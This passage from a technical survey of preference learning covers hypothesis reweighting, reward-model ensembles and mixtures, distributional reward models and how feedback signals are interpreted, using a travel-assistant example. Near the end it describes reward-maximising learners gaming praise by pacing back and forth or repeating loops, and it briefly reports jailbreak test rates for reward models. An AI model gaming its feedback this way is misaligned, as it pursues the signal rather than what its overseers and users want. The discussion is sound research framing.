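Their sequential version adds weights and uses the reweight, resample and perturb loop of a particle filter. It scores each particle on the last 40 examples:

wₖ ∝ P(last 40 examples | hₖ)^(1/T)

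The tempering value T falls steadily from 10 to 1 over 20 rounds. When T is 10, one extra mistake divides a particle's weight by about 1.3, and when T is 1, it divides the weight by 19. Weak particles therefore have time to improve before mistakes sharply reduce their weight. VPP resamples when the effective sample size falls below five. The optimizer then rewrites every particle, making cautious edits to the better half and freer ones to the rest.

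The pseudocode for this version has no acceptance test, so a bad rewrite stays in the set until a later round lowers its weight. The final predictions also use weights from before the last rewrite. Zhang and colleagues call the weighting pragmatic and say it is not a formal sequential Monte Carlo sampler, because it doesn't track how the weights should change from one value of T to the next.

None of VPP's seven tests concerns preferences. Three involve fitting a curve to numbers, two involve classifying points on a plane, and two involve finding a hidden rule for sequences of four integers. All use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an older open model, with 100 training examples. The table gives averages over three runs for four of the tasks:

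| Task | One run of the original method | Five runs combined equally | VPP, Metropolis-Hastings | VPP, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (squared error) | 8.68 | 4.54 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Quadratic curve (squared error) | 74.77 | 28.31 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
| Is the sum even? (accuracy) | 87.2% | 67.2% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Is there a zero? (accuracy) | 78.3% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |

On the even-sum task, at least one of the five original runs always found the right rule, but the wrong rules outvoted it. Weighting by likelihood solved this. VPP took about 15 times as long as one original run and about three times as long as five.

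The benefit of the acceptance test is less clear. In one experiment on the even-sum task, accuracy was 97.2% with the test and 75.0% without it. But two other experiments in the paper that also used the test and ten particles had accuracies of 90.6% and 75.6%. Three runs are too few to measure the effect.

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar cycle to people's preferences. The system keeps five sentences about what a user wants from a chatbot, such as concise details or cautious wording. When the user picks one of several responses, a language model scores every response under each sentence. The choice formula converts each sentence's scores into a probability of the user's pick, which is used to update that sentence's weight. The system skips greetings and other messages that reveal little about preferences. It also labels sentences by topic so that a preference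 about code need not affect a chat about cooking.

The researchers tested it on 50 people from PRISM, a collection of real feedback on chatbot responses. After 20 turns, it predicted the person's choice 61.4% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, which kept a running summary of the user's preferences. On 50 simulated users from another dataset, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%. The PRISM result is the best evidence here that weighing sentences helps with real preferences, although the comparison tests the whole system, including its memory, not just the weights.

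### Whether a model's score is a likelihood

If a system asks a language model how well a reading fits the feedback, instead of how probable the feedback is under the reading, the answer may partly reflect how common that preference is among travellers. The prior already accounts for this, so the system would count it twice. GOOD has this problem because it asks which list better represents the user. Tan and colleagues avoid it by asking how probable the words are given the plan. *Where and What* (2026) does the same for conversational recommendation. It compares the probability of a remark such as "Any other options?" if the user likes an item with its probability if the user dislikes it.

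Even when the model is asked in the right direction, its scores may be on the wrong scale. Suppose a model scores two flights 8 and 5 out of 10 under S. With β = 1, the choice formula gives the first flight a probability of 0.95. If the model expresses the same judgement as 0.8 and 0.5 out of 1, the probability is only 0.57. After five choices of the first flight, S would lead a neutral reading by 25 to 1 on the first scale and by 2 to 1 on the second. A designer can correct the scale by fitting β to a record of real choices, but only if the record contains enough of them.

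Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. They asked about related future events and looked for sets of answers that would guarantee a loss to anyone who bet on them, such as 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios failed for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. This matters for systems such as HyperTrace, which can score its sentences in separate calls, because the scores are comparable only if the model uses the same scale every time.

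Updating on evidence was harder. In one test, Filbry and colleagues gave models invented protein types and the exact probabilities of various measurements. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct type was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal system that also chose its own measurements. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched that system. In a harder version with no exact formula, reasoning was not enough, and models sometimes reported results of simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal system. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule.

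These results show that language models can do the arithmetic, but not that they can estimate how likely a tired parent is to book a one-stop flight, because the protein test supplied all the probabilities. Testing that requires comparing the models' estimates with people's actual choices. Models may also not allow enough for slips. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models did not lower their confidence properly when evidence was unreliable.

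*Agentic-Priors* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using the language model only to set a prior over numerical weights. The language model sets this prior by reasoning about how a user would trade off the features of a choice, and an ordinary choice model then updates the weights as the user chooses. Having the language model predict the choices directly, with past choices in the prompt, was never significantly better than this approach and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. However, the choice model can only learn about features it already has.

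### One reading in several wordings

A language model may express S as "avoids stopovers", "prefers nonstop flights", "dislikes changing planes" and "wants direct flights". If the assistant treats these as four separate readings alongside E and C, and gives all six equal prior probability, choice 1 raises the combined probability of the four stopover readings to 78% and leaves E with 20%. Choice 1 fits E and S equally well, so the gap between them comes only from the extra wordings.

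VPP's results show how common rewording is. After one run on the even-sum task, the ten particles contained only four different texts, all stating the same rule. The effective sample size in a sample run was nine, although the particles amounted to one hypothesis. That was harmless because the rule was correct, but it would be a problem if the system treated agreement among nine sentences as a sign of certainty.

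HyperTrace looks for reworded duplicates by converting sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If two sentences have a similarity of at least 0.8, it merges them and fills the empty place with a different kind of preference. This should catch most simple rewordings. But "avoids stopovers when travelling with children" and "avoids stopovers when travelling without children" share nearly all their words and could score as similar, even though they make opposite claims about when the preference applies.

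Comparing what the sentences predict is safer. The assistant can test two sentences on a varied set of flights, with and without children, and merge them only if they always lead to the same choices. It then has to divide one reading's prior among the wordings, because adding up the priors of four independently written sentences would preserve the double counting. The weights of copies made by resampling, however, have to be added, because the number of copies represents the original's probability.

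### Readings the model never writes

Merging duplicates doesn't help if the right reading is missing. When one language model writes all the candidates, they share its assumptions about what people want. The model may suggest price, comfort and timing for every traveller and never mention a child's bedtime. VPP treats the optimizer's first drafts as samples from a prior, but how often a model writes a reading may not match how many travellers have that preference. Agreement among the candidates may therefore reflect the model's biases.

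Feedback can correct those habits if at least one candidate contains the right idea, as it did on the even-sum task. A designer can make this more likely by asking for reasons on both sides of a choice, as *From Weights to Words* does, or by asking for kinds of preference that the current set lacks, as HyperTrace does. Using several language models may also help, although models trained on similar text are likely to miss some of the same ideas.

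The assistant can also keep a reading that means "none of these". GOOD always keeps a placeholder list for goals that it hasn't defined. In the travel example, such a reading could give every choice a probability of 0.5. If it started with the same probability as E, S and C, it would be at 40% after the three choices, compared with 26% each for E and S. The assistant would then have a reason to look for new candidates before trusting the old ones. It could also show the traveller the list and ask what is missing, which is easier to answer about sentences than about a table of weights.

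## Ensembles and mixtures of reward models

A system can represent candidate interpretations as several reward models trained on the same feedback, rather than as written sentences. In an ensemble, each model is a different interpretation of the same data, and at most one of them describes what the person wants. In a mixture, the data came from several reward functions, such as those of several people, and each of them is correct for its own part of the data.

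The two are easy to confuse because both consist of reward functions with weights that add up to one. The difference shows in how they explain a series of choices d₁, d₂ and so on:

Ensemble: P(D) = Σₖ wₖ · Πᵢ P(dᵢ | Rₖ)

Mixture: P(D) = Πᵢ Σₖ wₖ · P(dᵢ | Rₖ)

The symbol Π means multiplying over all choices. In an ensemble, a single reward function produced every choice, and wₖ is the probability that it was Rₖ. In a mixture, each choice can come from a different function, and wₖ is the share of choices that Rₖ produces.

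Suppose the travel assistant gives E and S a weight of one half each. Each reading alone gives the three choices a likelihood of 0.081, so the ensemble does too. The mixture represents two people who share an account, one avoiding early departures and the other avoiding stopovers. They would agree on choice 1 and disagree on choices 2 and 3, so the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. Before any priors are applied, the choices are almost three times as likely under the mixture as under the ensemble, which represents one person who made a mistake.

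### Training heads to disagree

The usual way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. The resulting models differ, as Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models did, but they may all rely on the same feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, attribute this to neural networks' bias towards simple functions. In their example, the training pictures all show either cows on grass or camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the background labels every training picture correctly, and an ensemble could consist entirely of such classifiers.

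Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads, which each learn to predict the training labels. It also needs unlabelled examples from the conditions in which the system will be used, such as pictures of cows in deserts. On these examples, it penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. Penalising agreement alone would not be enough, because a head could avoid the penalty by reversing another head's answers while still relying on the background. Reversed answers have high mutual information with the originals because they reveal them completely.

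Suppose the travel assistant has seen only choices between late nonstops and early one-stops, but its list of future flights includes late one-stops and early nonstops. Training two heads this way could produce one that follows E and one that follows S. A single labelled choice between a late one-stop and an early nonstop would then show which head to use.

Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on pictures of birds, with every waterbird in the training set shown on water and every landbird on land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background each method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%. Using a few new labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, since choosing between models helps only if one of them has learned the right feature. DivDis scored 82.4%.

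DivDis needs its unlabelled examples before training, and they must separate the features that are confounded in the labelled data. For example, a list of future flights in which every late flight is nonstop would not push the heads towards E and S.

### Reweighting a hundred heads

Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe) applies the same idea to large reward models without needing unlabelled examples for training. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attach 100 small heads to a trained reward model and then train the heads together on a standard set of comparisons.

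To keep the heads from becoming identical, they add a prior network to each one. This is a small network with random weights that never change, and its output is added to the head's:

fₖ(x) = learnedₖ(x) + fixed randomₖ(x)

Training adjusts the learned part so that the sum of the learned and random parts fits the comparisons. On answers similar to those in the training data, the learned part can compensate for the random part. Training doesn't ensure this on unfamiliar answers, so the heads can give them different scores. The 100 heads add 550,000 parameters to a two-billion-parameter model, an increase of about 0.03%.

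When a new user arrives, the system collects a few comparisons labelled by that user. It adds up each head's loss Lₖ on them and sets the head's weight to

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

It scores new answers with the weighted average of the heads. No retraining is needed, and the extra computing cost is under 1%.

For comparisons, the loss is 1 if the head ranks the pair wrongly and 0 if it ranks it correctly. Each mistake therefore divides a head's weight by e, or about 2.7, relative to a head that got the pair right. This is the same as applying Bayes' rule to 100 readings that start out equally likely, assuming the person gives the wrong answer 27% of the time.

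A bounded loss limits how much one wrong label can reduce the weight of the right head. Suppose a head gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 and the user clicks the wrong one. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, the head loses 6.9 and its weight falls by a factor of 1,000. The weight of a less certain head that gave both answers 0.5 falls only by half, so the wrong label multiplies its weight relative to the confident head by 500. With the 0-or-1 loss, the confident head's weight falls by a factor of only 2.7, and one later comparison that it gets right and the other head gets wrong makes up for that.

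This protection slows learning. On a dataset about declining harmful requests, cross-entropy was slightly more accurate than the 0-or-1 loss after one label, at 62.5% against 60.8%. After ten labels, cross-entropy was still at 62.3%, while the 0-or-1 loss had reached 71.3%.

The same update works for the travel assistant if E, S and C are the heads and a neutral reading counts as half a mistake. After choices 1 and 2, S has a weight of 0.63, compared with 0.85 in the posterior. After choice 3, E and S have 0.42 each and C has 0.16, close to the posterior's 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13.

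### What a few labels achieved

The main test used RewardBench, a suite of 27 preference datasets that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The system adapted to each dataset separately, using a few labels from that dataset. The table gives overall accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | Original | Heads averaged equally | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
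| 2 billion parameters | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

Adding the heads to the smaller model lowered its accuracy at first, and it took five labels per dataset to recover. With ten labels, the gain was 1.3 points. The paper presents these scores as better than those of leading models of the same sizes, but those models had no labels from the test datasets. The last column, which the researchers calculated using the test answers, shows that the heads contained more useful information than could be found with ten labels.

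In the wider test, which covered 32 datasets, Lee, Williams and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy. Besides RewardBench, the datasets included explanations for readers at five levels of education and the preferences of ten invented personas, so much of the evidence for personalisation comes from simulated users. In a test with human ratings of summaries, the summaries chosen by averaging the heads equally won 61.4% of comparisons, and using 16 labels raised this to 63.5%.

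The clearest test of competing readings used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, in which people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness:

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Heads averaged equally | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe, adapted to helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe, adapted to harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
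| Retrained on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Retrained on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Adapting HyRe to harmlessness lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. The paper's description of HyRe as keeping or slightly improving accuracy on the other goal is true only of adapting to helpfulness. Retraining for harmlessness lowered accuracy on helpfulness far more than HyRe did, but it also raised accuracy on harmlessness far more, to 73.3% compared with HyRe's 57.7%. HyRe's heads had learned from general comparisons, and probably none of them represented harmlessness well.

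HyRe did no better than equal averaging in four tests where the new data differed from the training data in other ways, including tests on satellite images and photos from wildlife cameras. The researchers suggest that these changes were not differences in preference, so the heads could not express the right behaviour. Ordinary retraining also overtakes HyRe once there are enough labels.

### How this differs from sampling the posterior

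HyRe updates its weights by Bayes' rule, but only over its 100 heads. A particle filter or a random walk can propose a new interpretation when the old ones fit badly, but HyRe's heads stay fixed after training, so it can only choose among or blend them. If none of the heads has learned that the traveller minds stopovers only when travelling with children, HyRe cannot reach that interpretation, however many labels it receives.

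The heads may not cover all the plausible readings. Lee, Williams and colleagues say they have no general guarantee against the heads collapsing into a single function, in which case the weights would make no difference. The random prior networks make the heads vary, but not necessarily in the ways that matter to people.

The starting weights also depend partly on chance during training. If 90 heads behave like S and ten like E, equal weights per head give S a prior of 90%. An assistant would then need more than two net choices in favour of E before E became as probable as S. Counting wordings of a sentence as separate readings caused the same problem.

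The paper also calls its update the unique coherent way to turn losses into weights, but the mathematical result it relies on determines only the update's form. The designer still has to decide how much one mistake should count. When the researchers made mistakes count 100 times as much as in the standard setting, nearly all the weight went to one head, and going from one label to 20 improved accuracy by only 0.02 points, compared with a full point in the standard setting.

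### Several reward functions from rankings

As evidence about one person accumulates, an ensemble's weights should end up on one head, or on heads that behave alike. A mixture's weights should instead settle at the real share of the feedback that comes from each reward function. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one holds cooked meals and has some space, and the bottom one is for toys but is nearly empty. People disagree about which is best, and a single reward function fitted to all their answers may suit none of them.

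Their method shows people several recorded robot movements and asks for a full ranking. It assumes that an unknown person m, with reward function Rₘ, gives the answer with probability αₘ. That person picks a favourite according to the choice formula, then picks a favourite from the rest, and so on until nothing is left. For a ranking x₁, x₂, …, x_K, the likelihood is

P(ranking) = Σₘ αₘ · Πᵢ [ exp(Rₘ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ≥ᵢ exp(Rₘ(xⱼ)) ]

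The inner sum covers the options remaining at step i. The method learns the reward functions and the shares αₘ together by drawing samples from their posterior. It assumes that there are several groups, and each sample is a complete mixture with a reward function and a share for every group. Variation between samples therefore represents uncertainty about what each group wants.

Rankings are harder to give than pairwise comparisons, but they can distinguish mixtures of preferences that comparisons cannot. Suppose half the answers come from someone who ranks three shelves top, middle, bottom, and half from someone who ranks them bottom, middle, top. Every pair of shelves then splits 50 to 50. The same happens if the two people rank them middle, top, bottom and bottom, top, middle, so even unlimited anonymous comparisons could not tell the two cases apart. But the best compromise is the middle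 shelf in the first case and the top shelf in the second. Asking for a favourite among all three shelves would separate the cases, because nobody picks the middle shelf in the first and nobody picks the top shelf in the second.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result for a model in which the rewards of different options are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. Comparisons of two options are not enough to recover the correlations, but choices of the best of three are. For mixtures, Myers and colleagues use an earlier theorem which guarantees that, with rare exceptions, rankings of K options can identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! (factorial) reward functions. Rankings of six options are therefore enough to identify two functions, and rankings of eight are enough for six.

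In simulations with two reward functions and 15 rankings of six options, the error of the two-function model fell as answers came in, while the typical error of a one-function model hardly changed. The researchers also ran studies with people, but these mainly compared ways of choosing the questions. In one, 24 people ranked landings of a simulated spacecraft after being told either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. In the other, 13 pairs of people ranked the banana movements. The same model can describe one person following two instructions or two people with different tastes, so a component of a mixture need not represent a person.

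The designer has to choose the number of components in advance, although trying several numbers may show which fits best. Each component can also be ambiguous. For example, separating a couple's choices may still leave E and S tied for one partner.

Knowing who gave each answer makes the problem easier. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons labelled by person, which record which of two courses of behaviour the person prefers overall and which better serves each of several named values. The method learns one shared score for each value and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights on those scores. It assumes that people largely agree about what serves a value and differ mainly in how much they care about it. Using fewer groups gives a simpler picture but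 predicts individuals less well.

### What one reward function does with a mixed crowd

For most reward models, developers fit a single function to everyone's answers, without using annotators' names or a mixture of functions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the result of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't in the model's input, such as who is answering, what instructions they had or what day it is.

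With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of options, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss leads to this condition for every option a:

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

Here p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c, and the sums run over the other options. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. Options with more wins must therefore get higher rewards. Ranking options by their average share of wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, so an ordinary reward model implicitly applies this rule to people's preferences.

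The result can be surprising even with three flights. Suppose 60% of an assistant's customers travel on business and 40% pay for themselves. The first flight is an expensive nonstop, and the other two are cheaper, one with a short stop and one with a long stop:

| Flight | Reward, business (60%) | Reward, self-paying (40%) | Average reward | Share of comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
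| Expensive nonstop | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Short stop | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Long stop | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

The nonstop has the highest average reward, and 60% of customers prefer it to each of the other flights. But the fitted model gives the highest reward to the short-stop flight, because everyone prefers it to the long-stop flight. The model predicts that 58% of customers would choose the short stop over the nonstop, when only 40% would. Without the long-stop flight, the nonstop would come first. So the fitted ranking of two flights can depend on which other flights were in the data.

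Customers could also manipulate the result. If the business travellers claimed to prefer the long stop to the short one, the short stop's share of wins would fall from 70% to 40%, and the nonstop would come first.

A majority can also outvote people who care much more. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training a reward model on the users' comparisons leads the chatbot to omit the grant, which slightly helps most users and seriously harms the students who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average reward from comparisons alone. They also show that ordinary fitting ranks options by average reward if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option,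 as simple mistakes might.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of rewards for each option instead of a single number. In one version, a network gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

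Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the means are equal. Another version gives each option a probability distribution over a set of possible rewards. In both versions, a wide spread indicates that something missing from the model's input affects how people judge the option.

The spread in distributional preference learning describes differences in the answers rather than a lack of evidence, so it can stay wide even with unlimited data. An ensemble's heads, by contrast, should agree more as data about one person accumulates.

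The researchers tested the method on the helpful and harmless comparisons without indicating to the model whether raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in rewards came from observable differences between the answers. For the version with means and standard deviations, the figure was 89% for the helpful data alone and 77% for the harmless data alone, but it fell to 53% for the two combined, which showed that the combined ratings depended on information the model lacked.

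The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with a set of possible rewards did so for 32.1% when answers were scored by their average reward, but for only 13.4% when they were scored by the 1st percentile, a value near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. Avoiding answers with a wide spread of possible rewards therefore worked well here, but it would be the wrong policy for the Pell Grant, because opinions about that information also vary widely and a cautious chatbot would leave it out.

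More recent work has dealt with a gap in the method. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone can't determine how wide the spread really is. They add two coarse labels for each answer, which indicate whether its reward is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points at which the normal curve reaches the two probabilities of passing, then

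s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the lower one with probability 0.84 and the higher one with probability 0.5. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1.

Fang and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. In their experiments, the coarse labels came from other models or from language-model judges' scores, so the scale of the spread depends on those models as well as on the people who made the comparisons.

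Even with the right scale, a separate spread for each option doesn't show how preferences for different options are related. It could show that people disagree about both the nonstop and the short stop, but not that the customers who love the nonstop are the ones who care little for the short stop. A mixture can represent that connection.

### One person or two?

The same answers can come from one inconsistent person or from a crowd of consistent people who differ. Lee, Williams and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probabilities in both cases. Its random disturbances can change each time one person chooses, or they can be fixed differences between people. However, the two cases call for different actions.

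Suppose the travel assistant gives E and S equal probability and is choosing among the three flights from the section on single fits. The late one-stop and the early nonstop are each worth 2.2 under one reading and 0 under the other, and the mid-morning flight is worth 1.32 under both. If there is one traveller, asking which of the first two they prefer has an expected reward of 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 even if the answer is right only 90% of the time, which is more than the 1.32 from booking the mid-morning flight.

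If the assistant wrongly assumes the account belongs to a couple who travel together, one wanting E and the other S, it will book the mid-morning flight every time. It will also see no reason to ask, because it expects half the answers to favour each flight.

Now suppose the account does belong to such a couple, but the assistant assumes there is one traveller. It repeatedly asks the same question about the late one-stop and the early nonstop, and a partner picked at random answers each time. Each answer multiplies the odds of one reading over the other by nine. After 20 answers, there is an 82% chance that one reading leads by at least two answers. The assistant then gives that reading a probability of at least 98.8%, although it leads only because one partner happened to answer more often. It books the late one-stop or the early nonstop, so one partner gets 2.2 and the other gets nothing,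 an average of 1.1. The mid-morning flight would have given each of them 1.32.

Including the couple as a separate reading would prevent this mistake. If the 20 answers split evenly, they are about 27,000 times as likely under a mixture of E and S as under either reading alone. However, a single traveller who didn't care which flight they took would be just as likely to give those answers.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish between three possible causes of an even split: one kind of person answering at random, two lasting groups with different preferences, or people who have no preference but must click something. Developers should average out random answers, personalise for lasting groups, and ask again or hold back when people have no preference.

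Asking the same person twice gives the missing information. Two answers from the couple's account differ half the time, but two answers from the same partner differ only 18% of the time. For a traveller who picks at random, both figures are 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly, provided that repeated answers are independent and the person's preference stays the same. A "no preference" button identifies the third case. The researchers tested these results only on artificial data built to match their assumptions, and real people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

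Some methods treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns the rewards together with how reliable each worker is. That makes sense when some workers click at random to get paid. But a system that judges reliability by agreement with others could also rate the self-paying travellers as unreliable, even though they answered every question carefully and disagreed because they wanted a cheaper flight.

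## Learning what the signals mean together with what the person wants

A system that rates self-paying travellers as unreliable has the wrong model of how their answers relate to what they want. Most of the methods described so far can make this mistake, because they fix the response model in advance and use it to compare reward functions. The travel assistant, for example, assumed that the traveller follows a preference nine times out of ten when it compared E, S and C.

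A fixed response model keeps the calculation simple, and the choice formula tolerates many errors because it never gives a choice a probability of zero. But a designer who doesn't think about the response model still uses one. In *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, Cederborg (2017) argues that every algorithm for learning from a teacher rests on some interpretation of the teacher's behaviour. An algorithm that imitates the teacher assumes that the teacher wants to be imitated. In his example, a teacher eating candy in front of the television may not want the learner to do the same, and certainly doesn't want the damaged teeth that predictably follow. If the learner finds a more efficient way to damage teeth, it has made a mistake that more precise observation would not have prevented.

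### Praise as a message and praise as a reward

A learner can treat each press of a praise button either as a reward to collect as often as possible or as information that its last action was a good one. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that evaluative feedback works best as information, and that people intend it that way.

They describe a trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a button and gives it food for each step towards the button. Under a response model in which the pigeon treats the food as information, it concludes that these steps are worth taking, and perhaps that the button leads to something good. Under one in which it simply maximises food, it also learns to value stepping away, because it can then step forward again and get more, so the same food favours pacing back and forth.

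Suppose the button is four steps away, the pigeon earns one unit of food for each step forward, and the lesson ends at the button. Walking straight there earns four units, while pacing back and forth for 40 steps earns 20. To remove the incentive to pace, the trainer would have to punish each step back at least as strongly as they reward each step forward, and do the same for every other loop the pigeon could find.

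Ho and three co-authors tested whether people teach this way by asking participants to use rewards and punishments to train a virtual dog to reach a goal along a particular path. Nearly all participants rewarded the dog for walking along the path as well as for arriving. Some dogs ran standard algorithms that maximise reward, and went back to an earlier part of the path to earn more. The participants kept rewarding them for the same steps, as people would if they meant the rewards as comments on each action.

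Cederborg describes an experiment in which an agent moved to a bad location and then took several good steps back to its starting point. Teachers tended to praise the recovery more than they had punished the mistake, so an agent could gain reward by repeating the loop. However, neither of the models tested fully explained how people used the buttons. Reading praise as a comment on an action is therefore still an approximation, though a better one than reading it as a reward.

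Policy Shaping, an algorithm that Cederborg discusses, uses the better approximation. It makes an action more likely in the same situation if the teacher approves of it, and less likely if the teacher disapproves. If the teacher is right nine times out of ten, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is correct by nine. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) report in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* that methods of this kind have generally performed better than methods that add the teacher's praise to the reward.

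The two response models also have different implications when feedback stops. Ho and colleagues describe Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences and later stops reading his work. Allen no longer has a reason to write that way if the praise was a reward, but if it was information about good writing, it is still true. A learner that maximises praise also does best by learning slowly if its teacher stops praising it once it has mastered the task.

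Even when a learner treats praise as information, it may not know what the information is about. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys may mean that sharing leads to friendships, which she already wants, or he may want her to value sharing for its own sake. A traveller who praises a nonstop booking may like nonstop flights in themselves or only because they arrive sooner, and the difference matters when a one-stop flight would arrive first.

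### A comparison with opposite meanings

The same answer to a comparison can also lead to opposite conclusions about what the person wants, depending on whether they judged the options by total reward or by regret.

Suppose the traveller is asked which of two bookings the assistant handled better. On a holiday weekend, the cheapest suitable flight cost £300 and the assistant paid £310. On a quiet Tuesday, the cheapest cost £80 and it paid £150. The traveller picks the holiday booking. If they were comparing total reward, they preferred a £310 flight to a £150 one, which is strong evidence that they don't want the cheapest ticket. But they may have been comparing regret, in which case choosing the booking that wasted £10 over the one that wasted £70 is evidence that they do want the cheapest ticket.

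Although the 2022 research mentioned earlier favours regret, the assistant doesn't have to settle the question in advance. It can keep both response models and update them together with the wants:

P(R, m | D) ∝ P(D | R, m) · P(R) · P(m)

Here m is the response model, and ∝ means "proportional to". The formula assumes that the two are independent before any feedback arrives.

The table shows this for a traveller who either wants the cheapest ticket or doesn't care about price. If the traveller wants the cheapest ticket, £50 is worth one unit of reward, with β = 1. After the holiday answer, the traveller makes five ordinary bookings, each time choosing a £90 flight over an otherwise identical £140 flight.

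| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the holiday answer | Posterior after that answer | Posterior after five more bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheapest, judges by total reward | 25% | 0.04 | 2% | 4% |
| Wants cheapest, judges by regret | 25% | 0.77 | 43% | 80% |
| Doesn't care about price, judges by total reward | 25% | 0.50 | 28% | 8% |
| Doesn't care about price, judges by regret | 25% | 0.50 | 28% | 8% |

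The five bookings have the same likelihood under both response models. Two flights on the same day share the same best alternative, so the difference in their regret equals the difference in their reward. The bookings are therefore evidence under either model that the traveller cares about price, and they raise the probability of this from 45% to 84%. If the traveller does care about price, the holiday answer makes sense only if they were judging by regret, so the probability of regret rises from 70% to 88%. An assistant that had assumed total reward from the start would still give "wants the cheapest" a probability of only 34%.

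The assistant could learn both what the signals meant and what the person wanted because some of the choices meant the same under either response model. Without such choices, it may be unable to learn both, because behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how rationally they pursue it, as a theorem in the next section shows.

### Words of unknown meaning

So far, the assistant has at least known which option the traveller picked. In a harder case, it doesn't know whether a signal means yes or no. It is like someone who knows neither chess nor French and has to learn chess from a teacher who speaks only French.

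Designers usually avoid the problem with a calibration phase. The person first works through a task the system already knows so that it can learn their signals, then teaches it something new. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour* points out that fixing the meanings in advance takes engineering skill and prevents people from using the signals they prefer.

*Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (2011) describes a system that learns a task together with the unknown and noisy protocol its teacher uses to give feedback. The system, which was tested in simulation, starts with a few signs it understands and works out the meaning of new ones. Later work by Grizou and his co-workers removed the need for known signs. In their first demonstration, a pick-and-place robot had to find out which arrangement of cubes the user had in mind.

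The robot has a list of possible tasks. For each task, it labels every signal with the meaning it would need to have if that task were the true one. It then prefers the task under which each signal keeps the same meaning throughout.

The travel assistant can use this method to work out whether the traveller wants to avoid early departures (E) or stopovers (S). It suggests flights, and the traveller answers "mep" or "dov". One word means yes and the other means no, but the assistant doesn't know which is which.

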